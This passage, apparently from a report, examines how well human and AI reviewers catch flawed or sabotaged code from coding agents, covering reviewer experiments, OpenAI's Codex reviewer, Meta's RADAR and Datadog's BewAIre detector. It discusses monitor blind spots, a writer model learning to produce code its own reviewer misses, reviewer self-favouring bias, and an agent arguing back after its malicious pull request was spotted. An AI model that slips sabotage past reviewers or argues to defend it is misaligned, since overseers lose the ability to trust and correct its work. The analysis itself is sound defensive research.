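The results for reviewers without instructions depended partly on what they thought their job was. The one person who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Several who missed it were looking at the code's structure or readability. Three people said finding the MD5 problem wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone else would do a separate security assessment.

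More surprisingly, the checklists added little, even though the shorter one was close to a list of hints. One explanation is that an item about password protection helps only someone who knows which algorithms are safe. One participant considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. Others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful, but 10 of these said they could have found the flaws without it.

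The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from the tailored checklist. Reviewers who had it found the MD5 problem 7 percentage points more often than those given only the instruction. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 13 points worse to 28 points better by a standard estimate.

Asking reviewers directly to look for vulnerabilities seems to work better than hinting at their role. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to get 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in a particular role before reviewing code. This had no significant effect on the reviews, and the developers' attention to security was intermittent.

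The request might not keep working. Braz and colleagues measured one review per person, but a company would show the same sentence on every pull request, and developers might soon stop reading it. Looking for security flaws may also take attention away from other bugs. In the 2021 experiment, 76 of the 146 participants found the ordinary bug in their first review, but nobody found it in the second, when they were searching for a vulnerability.

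### What a second or third reader adds

The 2022 results also allow a rough estimate of how much extra reviewers help. Suppose a team picks reviewers at random from one of the groups in that experiment, and each works alone. If one reviewer has a 21% chance of finding the use of MD5, there is a 38% chance that at least one of two reviewers finds it.

| Flaw and instruction | One reader | Two readers | Three readers |
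|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the log, no instruction | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Use of MD5, no instruction | 21% | 38% | 51% |
| Password in the log, security instruction | 46% | 71% | 85% |
| Use of MD5, security instruction | 61% | 85% | 94% |

One reviewer who is looking for security problems is therefore more likely to catch each flaw than three who are not. A team with limited time should start by telling its reviewer to look for security problems, and add more reviewers afterwards.

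Real teams would probably gain less from a second reader than the table suggests. Colleagues often share training and blind spots, and reviewers who know someone else will check a change may read it less carefully. Studies of real projects have had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite several that linked more reviewers to better security and one, on Chromium, that contradicted them. Another Chromium study, by Di Biase and colleagues, found initial evidence that reviews with more than two reviewers were better at finding security issues. Projects may assign more people to riskier changes, which would make extra reviewers look less useful than they are.

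In an older experiment that Braz and Bacchelli cite, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, so a team can't prevent missed vulnerabilities just by giving the review to its most senior member.

The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities in that experiment also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have had a lower threshold for raising an issue. Every change in the two Zurich experiments contained a flaw, so they measured detection rates but not how often the same reviewers would have objected to a harmless change. The security instruction may have made people more suspicious of every change, and adding reviewers also adds their false alarms.

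### How people review code written by agents

The developer who asked for an agent's edit is the first person who could check it, but may know little about the code. *Code Semantic Zooming* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants who had built a program with Claude Code correctly answered only 3 of 32 questions about how it worked. With the researchers' own tool, designed to help people understand the code, participants got 18 right. The questions covered details such as which algorithm a game used, so they didn't test whether anyone would catch a flaw. But a developer who doesn't know how the invoicing software decides who may see an invoice is unlikely to notice if an edit changes those rules.

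*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. A person took part in reviewing only about 16%. Someone can read a change and merge it without leaving a review, so these figures probably understate how much people read.

The comparison looks different in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people.

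| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |

A person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's, so reviewers were not ignoring agents' work in particular. However, about 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much anyone has evaluated the code.

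How much human review a pull request gets also depends on which agent wrote it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that pull requests from GitHub's Copilot received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, while those from Devin and Codex typically received one or two quick reviews.

### Volume and habituation

Reviewers may also pay less attention as they get used to an agent's work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over about seven months of 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Both rates are low because many reviews neither approve a change nor ask for corrections. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

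The agents' changes did not get shorter over this period, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many harmless examples. This is plausible, and the study of 1,053 testers approving command prompts found a similar pattern, with testers stopping fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

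However, the testers' study had known dangerous commands to count, while Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. All the main agents in their data received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the code had improved. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes waiting time and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

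Some increase in trust could be reasonable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports signs of hardcoded passwords or keys in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, and found no type of vulnerability that was clearly more common in agents' code overall. But a reviewer who has correctly learned that most of an agent's changes are fine is still poorly prepared to catch the rare one that isn't.

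### Trust in the author and the difficulty of the code

When asked directly, reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if part of it remained uncertain, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

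People can be less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones even when both have passed automated tests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed these tests (CI). For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. The survey always asked about human-written changes first and worded the two questions differently, so the paper treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship.

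Experiments give much weaker support for this strictness. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision. They varied whether the revision was correct, how complex the code was, and whether it was labeled human-written or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions. Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller experiments with students. In one, a machine label slightly reduced acceptance, and in the other, students checked code more when they knew a model had written it. Overall, a team shouldn't count on an "AI-written" label to make its reviewers careful.

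Participants in the experiment by Singh and colleagues accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. This supports having agents submit small, simple changes, but it is only indirect evidence about length, since a long change can be simple. The two Zurich experiments used changes of about 140 to 160 lines and didn't vary the length, so they can't show how quickly detection would fall in a change of 2,000 lines.

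### Is sabotage harder or easier to see than a mistake?

The flaws planted in the Zurich experiments were the kind of mistakes programmers make by accident, not concealed sabotage. There are reasonable arguments that reviewers would do either worse or better against sabotage.

Reviewers might do worse against sabotage because a saboteur wants the change to look right. An accidental flaw can be obvious to anyone who knows the pattern, as the SQL injection was to most reviewers, but a person or model hiding something would avoid such a familiar pattern. The change can also come with a convincing explanation. Sinan Can Demir had correctly identified the pull request to myNetwork as malicious, but began to doubt himself when the agent argued back.

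On the other hand, sabotage often needs code that the task doesn't call for. The web service in the 2022 experiment had to protect its passwords, so only a reviewer who knew that MD5 was unsafe could recognise the mistake. In the 2003 attempt to sabotage Linux, the added lines handled user identities in a function that had no reason to. A reviewer can ask why a line is there without knowing much about security. Likewise, the deleted administrator check should stand out in a change meant to fix the date format.

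This advantage disappears when the task itself involves the sensitive code. If the user had asked the agent to reorganise the invoicing software's permissions, a missing check could look like part of the job. The advantage also shrinks when agents routinely make small unrequested improvements, because reviewers get used to seeing unrelated lines. The second argument seems stronger for a small change with a clear purpose, provided someone reads the whole diff and compares it with the task.

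The participants also worked outside their own codebases, so they may have done better or worse than a project's own developers would. The developers of the invoicing software, unlike an outsider, would know whether the administrator check had moved to another file. But they would also have other work waiting, and might trust the colleague or agent that wrote the change. The volunteers in the Zurich studies had only one change to review and knew researchers would look at their answers. They were also unusually willing, since only 150 of the 522 people who opened the second experiment ended up in its results.

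A direct test would have developers review changes to their own software, mixed in with their normal work. Some changes would contain accidental flaws and some would contain concealed sabotage. Others would be harmless, so that the researchers could also count false alarms.

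## AI reviewers built to find mistakes: OpenAI and Meta

A company can run an AI reviewer on every pull request, however many its agents open. OpenAI built a reviewer that comments on possible bugs, and Meta built a system that decides which changes can skip human review. Both systems were built mainly to catch ordinary mistakes, and neither company's account includes a detection rate for deliberate sabotage. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the ordinary bugs in an independent benchmark.

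### More code than people can review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per human-merged diff grew by 105.9% in a year, and diffs per developer grew by 51%. If both figures cover the same diffs, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to review. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth in diffs to AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling. At OpenAI, weekly pull requests more than doubled between late 2025 and July 2026, according to *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026).

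Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Most (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, though 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so had an interest in finding a bottleneck.

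AI review may not relieve the pressure by itself. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the busiest teams may have adopted AI review first.

### What OpenAI's reviewer can examine

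OpenAI trained its code reviewer as part of its Codex models. It is separate from Codex's Auto-review, which decides whether to allow actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that most earlier AI reviewers received only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines. This is the fastest method, but it doesn't show the reviewer how the change affects the rest of the software. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms.

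OpenAI then gave the model access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

The deleted administrator check shows why this access matters. A model that receives only the diff of src/invoices.py can see the deletion, but has to guess whether the company moved the check to another file. With the repository, it can search for the check. If it can also run the software, it can log in as an ordinary customer and request someone else's invoice, which would settle the question. Running the software requires a working copy of the system, and Trębacz says the reviewer often lacks the full environment, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The reviewer also can't know everything the developer intended.

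A team can supply some of the missing context by writing rules in a repository file that Codex reads. For example, a rule could require the invoicing software to always check who is asking for an invoice. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer made 58.3% of the required comments without such rules and 98% with them. But the tests measured violations of rules already written, so the 98% doesn't extend to harm that nobody anticipated. Srikanth describes Codex as an additional reviewer and leaves enforcement to tests, branch protections and required approvals.

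### When is a comment worth making?

OpenAI deliberately accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore or bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as a formula for the value of a comment:

(chance the comment is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking any comment takes $20 of a developer's time, and a false alarm costs another $50 in distraction and lost trust. The reviewer assigns a 90% probability to a small bug that would cost $200 to fix later, and a 2% probability to a backdoor on another line that would cost the company $500,000. These numbers are invented.

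| Possible comment | Expected saving | Checking cost | Expected false alarm cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug, 90% likely | $180 | $20 | $5 | $155 |
| Backdoor, 2% likely | $10,000 | $20 | $49 | $9,931 |
| Same backdoor, valued like a small bug | $4 | $20 | $49 | −$65 |

Under the formula, the backdoor warning is worth far more than the bug report, even though the warning is probably wrong. Fifty such warnings would cost $3,450 in checking and false alarms, and on average one of them would save $500,000.

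A reviewer tuned for few false alarms can still fail to report a possible backdoor, because in practice it may apply a simpler rule than the formula. One of the instructions OpenAI tested told the model to report only the most critical and certain problems. A backdoor with a 2% probability is critical but far from certain. If the reviewer comments only when it assigns a problem at least 80% probability, it reports the small bug and leaves out the backdoor. It also leaves out the backdoor if it treats the suspicious line as an ordinary bug, as in the last row of the table.

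Feedback from developers could reinforce this. OpenAI tracks whether people react positively to a comment and whether they change the code. By those measures, 49 of the 50 backdoor warnings would count as failures, and the remaining one would count no more than a useful bug report. Trębacz acknowledges that OpenAI risks focusing on what it can measure at the expense of the worst cases.

Lowering the required confidence would create another problem. With these costs, a comment about a small bug is worth making if it is at least 28% likely to be right, but a backdoor warning is worth making at about 0.014%, or one chance in 7,000. Checking that a model's estimates are accurate at that level would be very hard. A reviewer with such a low threshold might comment on nearly every edit to sensitive code, and developers would soon stop reading its comments. Each false alarm would then cost much more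 than $50, because developers would miss real warnings too.

A more practical approach would be to send warnings about unlikely but severe problems to a security team, or to use a lower threshold only for code that controls money or access. OpenAI's reviewer supports the second option, since a team can set separate guidelines for each part of a repository.

### What OpenAI's deployment figures measure

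By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and it also reviewed every pull request inside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

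These are good results for a tool that has to earn developers' attention, but none of them measures the share of bugs the reviewer catches. The 64% of Codex pull requests that received no comment may include bugs the reviewer missed. A code change after a comment doesn't prove the comment was right, and an author may ignore a correct one. Trębacz recalls spending an hour on a comment about her own code before finding that the reviewer was right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments found it hard to judge them on code they didn't maintain.

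OpenAI measured recall on a set of known problems, which an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Researchers varied how much computation the newer reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. As computation was reduced, however, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on human-written code. Reducing the computation for review could therefore lower a company's recall most where agents write most of the code.

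This test leaves out any bug the earlier reviewer missed. It also can't count new discoveries, because nobody has confirmed whether they are real.

A test at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, came closer to measuring what AI review adds to human review. Engineers there ran Codex on old pull requests that had passed review and later contributed to incidents. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that in about 22% of the incidents, the engineers responsible agreed that Codex's comments would have made a difference. This is a substantial gain, since human reviewers had missed these problems. But OpenAI published the result to promote its product, and the engineers already knew about the incidents when they judged the comments. The published account also doesn't include the number of false alarms. The test covered ordinary incidents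 and is separate from Datadog's own detector for malicious changes.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. Their evidence so far is encouraging because fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI have needed bug fixes afterwards.

### Meta's RADAR: choosing which diffs need a person

OpenAI's reviewer gives advice, whereas Meta's RADAR can let a diff into the codebase without any human review. Adams and colleagues describe a series of checks, and a diff that fails any of them goes to a person:

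1. RADAR sorts diffs by author. Engineers approve some fixed, rule-based rewrites once for all the diffs they produce, and these skip the later steps. Other diffs from people and AI tools continue.
2. Rules exclude some work altogether, including open-source code and code covered by US financial reporting law. One of Meta's AI tools works from sets of instructions called runbooks, and each runbook must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident.
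3. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the diff is to cause an incident. For human-written diffs, only the safest 5% continue by default. For automated ones, the limit is usually the safest 20% or 50%.
4. A language model reads the code. It must place every change in a safe category, such as added tests or documentation, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security flaw, sends the diff to a person.
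5. Automated checks, such as builds and tests, have to give acceptable results before the diff merges.

After an automated diff passes, it waits for a set period during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge a diff that passes and have it reviewed afterwards, or skip review entirely if the diff meets stricter criteria. Parts of Meta can set their own limits, and one part effectively ignores the risk score for automated diffs and relies on the language model.

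RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them by the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The diffs it reviewed were reverted, or undone after merging, at one-third the rate of other diffs and had one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

Meta built the risk score to predict incidents, and RADAR takes the diffs with low scores. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100,000 diffs cause 100 incidents. The flagged 10,000 cause 60 of them, a rate of 0.6%, while the other 90,000 cause 40, a rate of about 0.04%. Selection alone makes the second group's rate more than 13 times lower. RADAR usually admits a much narrower group and adds its own exclusions, so selection, rather than better review, could explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference between RADAR and human reviewers.

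The two groups also don't cleanly separate AI review from human review. The incident rate covers every diff that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge itself, some of which presumably went on to a human reviewer.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random and that the comparison isn't causal. A footnote offers more direct evidence. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, but they made that judgement in hindsight. Meta could get a better answer by randomly sending some eligible diffs to a human reviewer and comparing the outcomes.

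The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. This probably means that human-reviewed diffs took several times as long. The reported 35% reduction in median review time is more plausible, but it has the same selection problem, because simple diffs are quicker to review anyway.

RADAR is still a sensible idea if reviewers can't read everything, because it lets them spend their time on the riskiest diffs. But a low incident rate is weak evidence that no sabotage got through, because a backdoor may cause no incident until someone uses it. The data behind a risk score based on past incidents may also include few or no backdoors. If a diff like the one that deletes the administrator check got a low risk score, the language model would be the main safeguard left. Its list of risks includes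 ways around authentication, so it might well send the diff to a person, but Meta's paper doesn't report how often the model recognises such flaws.

### An independent benchmark: about a third of known bugs

Researchers at the software company Nutanix built a benchmark from bugs that developers had fixed in open-source Python projects. For each bug, they traced the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them and asked AI reviewers to review that pull request. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 174 of these tasks. Each model reviewed the diff once, and in a second setup it also criticised and revised its own review. The researchers also tested Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist.

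| Reviewer | Known bugs found in one pass | Known bugs found after revising |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | not tested |

The two GPT-5 models did better on serious bugs than on less serious ones, while Gemma and GPT-OSS showed no clear difference. After revising its work, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such tools should assist human reviewers and not decide what to merge.

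On average, the judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, yet it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. People can therefore like a reviewer's comments even when it misses most bugs. OpenAI's reviewer could also miss many bugs despite the high share of positive reactions to it.

The usefulness scores are less reliable than the detection rates because they depend heavily on which AI model does the judging. For the revised reviews by GPT-5 mini, one judge rated 97.5% of the comments useful and another rated 41.7% useful, while the judges' detection rates for the same reviews ranged only from 28.2% to 37.4%. In the benchmark's first version, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), revising lowered GPT-5.2's usefulness score from 84% to 66%. The newer version showed a small improvement instead, so it is unclear whether finding more bugs has to mean more unhelpful comments.

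These results probably understate what a good reviewer can do today. Apart from Gemini Code Assist, whose design is secret, the reviewers received only the diff and the pull request's title and description. They lacked the ability to search the repository and run code, which OpenAI found very helpful. GPT-5.2 also dates from 2025. However, the bugs and their fixes are public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

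The benchmark also has two gaps that matter for detecting sabotage. None of the 174 bugs had security as its main impact. Every pull request contained a known bug, so the benchmark can't measure how often a reviewer would flag a harmless pull request.

### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. OpenAI's Codex similarly uses the same underlying model to write and review code. If the model can't identify a certain way of storing passwords as unsafe, it may write code that uses that method and then approve it in review.

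Experiments suggest a model can still catch many of its own mistakes, and a different model isn't always a better reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned a final version. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

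| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 failed programs and broke 6 that had passed when it reviewed its own work, but fixed 3 and broke 13 when it reviewed Claude's. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence. A reviewer that only comments would do less damage, since the author could reject a bad suggestion. The programs were also solutions to short puzzles rather than changes to a large codebase.

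Two different models can still find more errors than one model used twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors on average, while one by Claude and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also had incomplete records for the reviews by Claude and excluded one set whose origin was uncertain.

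A model may also be too lenient because it recognises work as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten leading models rated code more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for work a model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for work by other models or people. A company that has to use one model for both writing and reviewing should at least start the review in a new session. Song found only a small, statistically uncertain benefit from doing so, but it takes very little effort.

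The concern is more serious if a model learns to write code that its own reviewer won't flag. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for this but have no clean way to measure it. They compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in human-written code, and report that it remains similarly effective on both. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison can't reveal flaws that the reviewer never notices. If the reviewer started commenting less on Codex's code, the code might have improved, or the writer and reviewer might have come to share more blind spots. To tell which, OpenAI would need to test the reviewer on code with a known number of planted flaws.

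## Datadog's detector for malicious code changes

Datadog, the monitoring company that tried Codex on its old incidents, also built its own reviewer, BewAIre, and tested it on changes it knew to be malicious. BewAIre uses language models to judge whether a change was meant to do harm, whereas reviewers like OpenAI's are tuned to find bugs. It is a semantic check, meaning it judges what code does or is for instead of matching it against known patterns.

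Datadog's figures suggest that BewAIre catches most attacks with very few false alarms, but Datadog sells the system and built the test set. *AI-Enhanced Static Code Analysis*, part of Datadog's product documentation, lists the feature as a preview that supports only GitHub repositories.

### How the first version worked

Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, describe the version that Datadog was running in 2025, when the company had nearly 10,000 pull requests a week:

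1. BewAIre extracts the diff from each pull request.
2. It adds metadata, such as the author and the type of repository.
3. A language model reads all of this and classifies the change as benign or malicious, with a written explanation.
4. A malicious verdict becomes an alert for Datadog's security engineers.

The metadata helps because the same lines of code can be routine from one author and suspicious from another. In March 2025, an attacker with a stolen access token altered tj-actions/changed-files, a popular tool for automated builds, so that it leaked secrets from the projects that used it. The attacker disguised the change as the work of a bot that updates dependencies. Datadog later ran BewAIre on this change, and BewAIre's explanation listed the misleading description and the missing signature as well as the theft. The test is weaker than it looks because the attack was already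 well known and the model's training data may have included reports of it.

When a diff is too large for the model to handle well, BewAIre splits it into pieces and classifies each one. If it classifies any piece as malicious, it classifies the whole pull request as malicious. Each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces at random, a harmless diff of 50 pieces would have about a 39% chance of being flagged.

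The early prototypes had a false positive rate of over 10%, or about 1,000 false alarms a week at Datadog's volume. Over six months, Lamb and colleagues lowered the rate to under 0.03%, or about three a week. They described recurring false alarms in the model's instructions, excluded some patterns they considered safe, and collected more labeled examples. For several months they also ran the system in the background while security teams checked every alert. Better instructions and data helped more than newer models. The exclusions carry some risk because they can also suppress real alarms.

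### A detection rate of about 87%

Lamb and colleagues report that the detector correctly classified over 99.3% of the pull requests in a test set of hundreds. Accuracy can be misleading when most changes are harmless. If 5% of the test set were malicious, a system that called everything benign would be 95% accurate.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving the malicious and harmless changes equal weight:

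balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 100% − false positive rate) ÷ 2

BewAIre scored over 93.5%, compared with 50% for a system that labeled everything benign. With a false positive rate of 0.03%, the formula gives a detection rate of 2 × 93.5% − 99.97%, or about 87%, so BewAIre would miss about one malicious change in eight.

This calculation assumes that both figures come from the same data, which they probably don't. One false alarm in a test set of a few hundred pull requests would be a rate of more than 0.1%, so the 0.03% more likely comes from the months in which security teams checked real alerts. This hardly affects the estimate, because the detection rate would be 87% with no false positives in the test set and slightly higher with a few.

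The small number of malicious examples matters more. The two accuracy figures are consistent if about 5% of the test changes were malicious. A set of 600 would then contain about 32 malicious changes, of which BewAIre missed four. By a standard estimate, the true detection rate could be between about 71% and 96%.

BewAIre caught every malicious change linked to known compromises of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Its misses were probably among the other attacks, some of which Datadog's engineers and language models had written to be hard to detect. Lamb and colleagues used their labeled examples to improve the system and don't mention keeping a separate set for the final test, so it might do worse on attacks unlike the ones they collected.

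### How many alerts are real

If one of Datadog's 10,000 weekly pull requests were a real attack, BewAIre would raise about three false alarms and have an 87% chance of flagging the attack, so roughly one alert in four or five would be real. That proportion changes a great deal with the false positive rate and the number of attacks. The figures below all assume the same 87% detection rate.

| Real attacks | False positive rate | False alarms a week | Share of alerts that are real |
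|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 10% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,150 |
| One a week | 0.03% | 3 | 1 in 4 or 5 |
| One a month | 0.03% | 3 | 1 in 16 |
| One a year | 0.03% | 3 | 1 in 180 |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same kind of calculation for systems that search computer logs for intrusions. He imagined a small network that produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

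Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system, and the same is true of BewAIre. With one attack a week, raising the detection rate from 87% to 100% would increase the share of alerts that are real only from 22% to 25%. Lowering the false positive rate from 0.03% to 0.01% would raise that share to 47%.

He also expected people to learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. This could happen at Datadog if real attacks are rare. But four alerts a week is a light workload, and each comes with an explanation that an engineer can check against the code. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, a later account of the system, that it also catches penetration tests and bug bounty work, in which people attack a company's systems with its permission.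 These give the engineers more real alerts, and Datadog could also use them to measure the detection rate regularly if it counted the tests that BewAIre missed.

A low false positive rate doesn't reduce the number of missed attacks. With one attack a week and a miss rate of 13%, about seven attacks a year would get through. A benign verdict is also less reassuring than it sounds, because 9,999 of the 10,000 changes are harmless, and a system that called every change benign would be right 99.99% of the time.

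### A cheap filter, then an investigating agent

Datadog later divided the work between two models, because stronger models were more accurate but cost more. An inexpensive model now screens every change, and an agent based on a stronger model investigates only the changes it flags as suspicious. The agent can open other files, look through the author's past contributions and check any new dependencies. Claude Code's auto mode classifier uses a similar two-stage process.

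Doutre and colleagues tested this design on 690 diffs and reported its accuracy and number of false positives. Subtracting the false positives from the total number of errors, which can be calculated from the accuracy, gives the number of misses.

| | Before adding the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 672 (97.4%) | 689 (99.86%) |
| False positives | 17 | 0 |
| Misses | 1 | 1 |

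All of the improvement came from removing false alarms. If the first column is for the filter alone, both misses must be the same change, because the agent never sees changes the filter has cleared.

Doctors often combine two tests in this way, for example to diagnose HIV. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article about tests for tropical diseases, gives formulas for the combined result that work equally well for code:

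combined detection rate = filter's detection rate × agent's detection rate

combined false positive rate = filter's false positive rate × agent's false positive rate

The agent's rates here apply only to the changes that reach it. As a made-up example, suppose the filter flags 95% of malicious changes and 3% of harmless ones, and the agent then confirms 98% of the malicious changes it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Together, the filter and agent would detect 93.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.03%. A perfect agent would remove the remaining false alarms but could raise the detection rate only to the filter's 95%.

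The filter therefore has to flag anything doubtful, and Doutre and colleagues say they had to make it extra sensitive. This probably explains why the 17 false positives are at least 2.5% of the harmless diffs, far above the 0.03% reported for the first version. The test set may also contain more harmless changes that look risky than Datadog sees in a normal week.

Doutre and colleagues report that the filter sometimes accepted web addresses that imitated Datadog's own, because it had no tools for checking them. The agent had those tools but would not have received a change that the filter had cleared. Datadog fixed this by adding an ordinary program that compares addresses with a list of likely imitations before the filter gives its verdict.

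BewAIre missed one malicious change in 690 diffs, but its detection rate depends on how many of the diffs were malicious, which Datadog doesn't report. If 5% were, as in the estimate for the first version, BewAIre caught 34 of 35, or 97%, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to nearly 100%. The same assumption leaves about 655 harmless diffs. BewAIre flagged none of them, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.46% by a standard estimate, which would mean 46 false alarms a week.

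### Whole packages

A pull request may change only the version number of a dependency and still bring in thousands of lines that nobody at the company wrote. Datadog therefore extended BewAIre to whole software packages. BewAIre caught 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. In May 2026, it detected a malicious release of the npm package node-ipc within five minutes, and Datadog told its customers less than 50 minutes later.

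Packages are often too large for the agent to read in full. In the approach that worked best, the agent gets an outline of the package and opens only the files it needs. Doutre and colleagues estimate that checking a median-size package costs about 2.5 cents, assuming the filter clears 95% of packages. Running the agent on such a package costs about 17 cents, so running it on every package would cost several times more.

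The 95.5% detection rate may be higher than the rate for malicious packages in general. Datadog Security Labs' *Open-Source Dataset of Malicious Software Packages* (2023) warns that the collection may be unrepresentative, because a single Datadog tool found most of the packages. Many were also near-copies, with more than 500 in one group when the collection held about 1,500. *I will find you and I will flag you* (Tafani-Dereeper and Doutre, 2026) reports that the collection has since grown to over 22,000 samples, so the proportions may have changed. But Datadog now also adds packages that BewAIre flags and a person confirms. A package that none of Datadog's tools detected is unlikely to be in the collection, so the detection rate mostly reflects the kinds of attack Datadog already knows how to find.

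These figures for BewAIre all come from Datadog. In an independent test, *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that code-review products from Anthropic and GitHub missed 21% to 38% of attacks spread over several pull requests.

### The attack of February 2026

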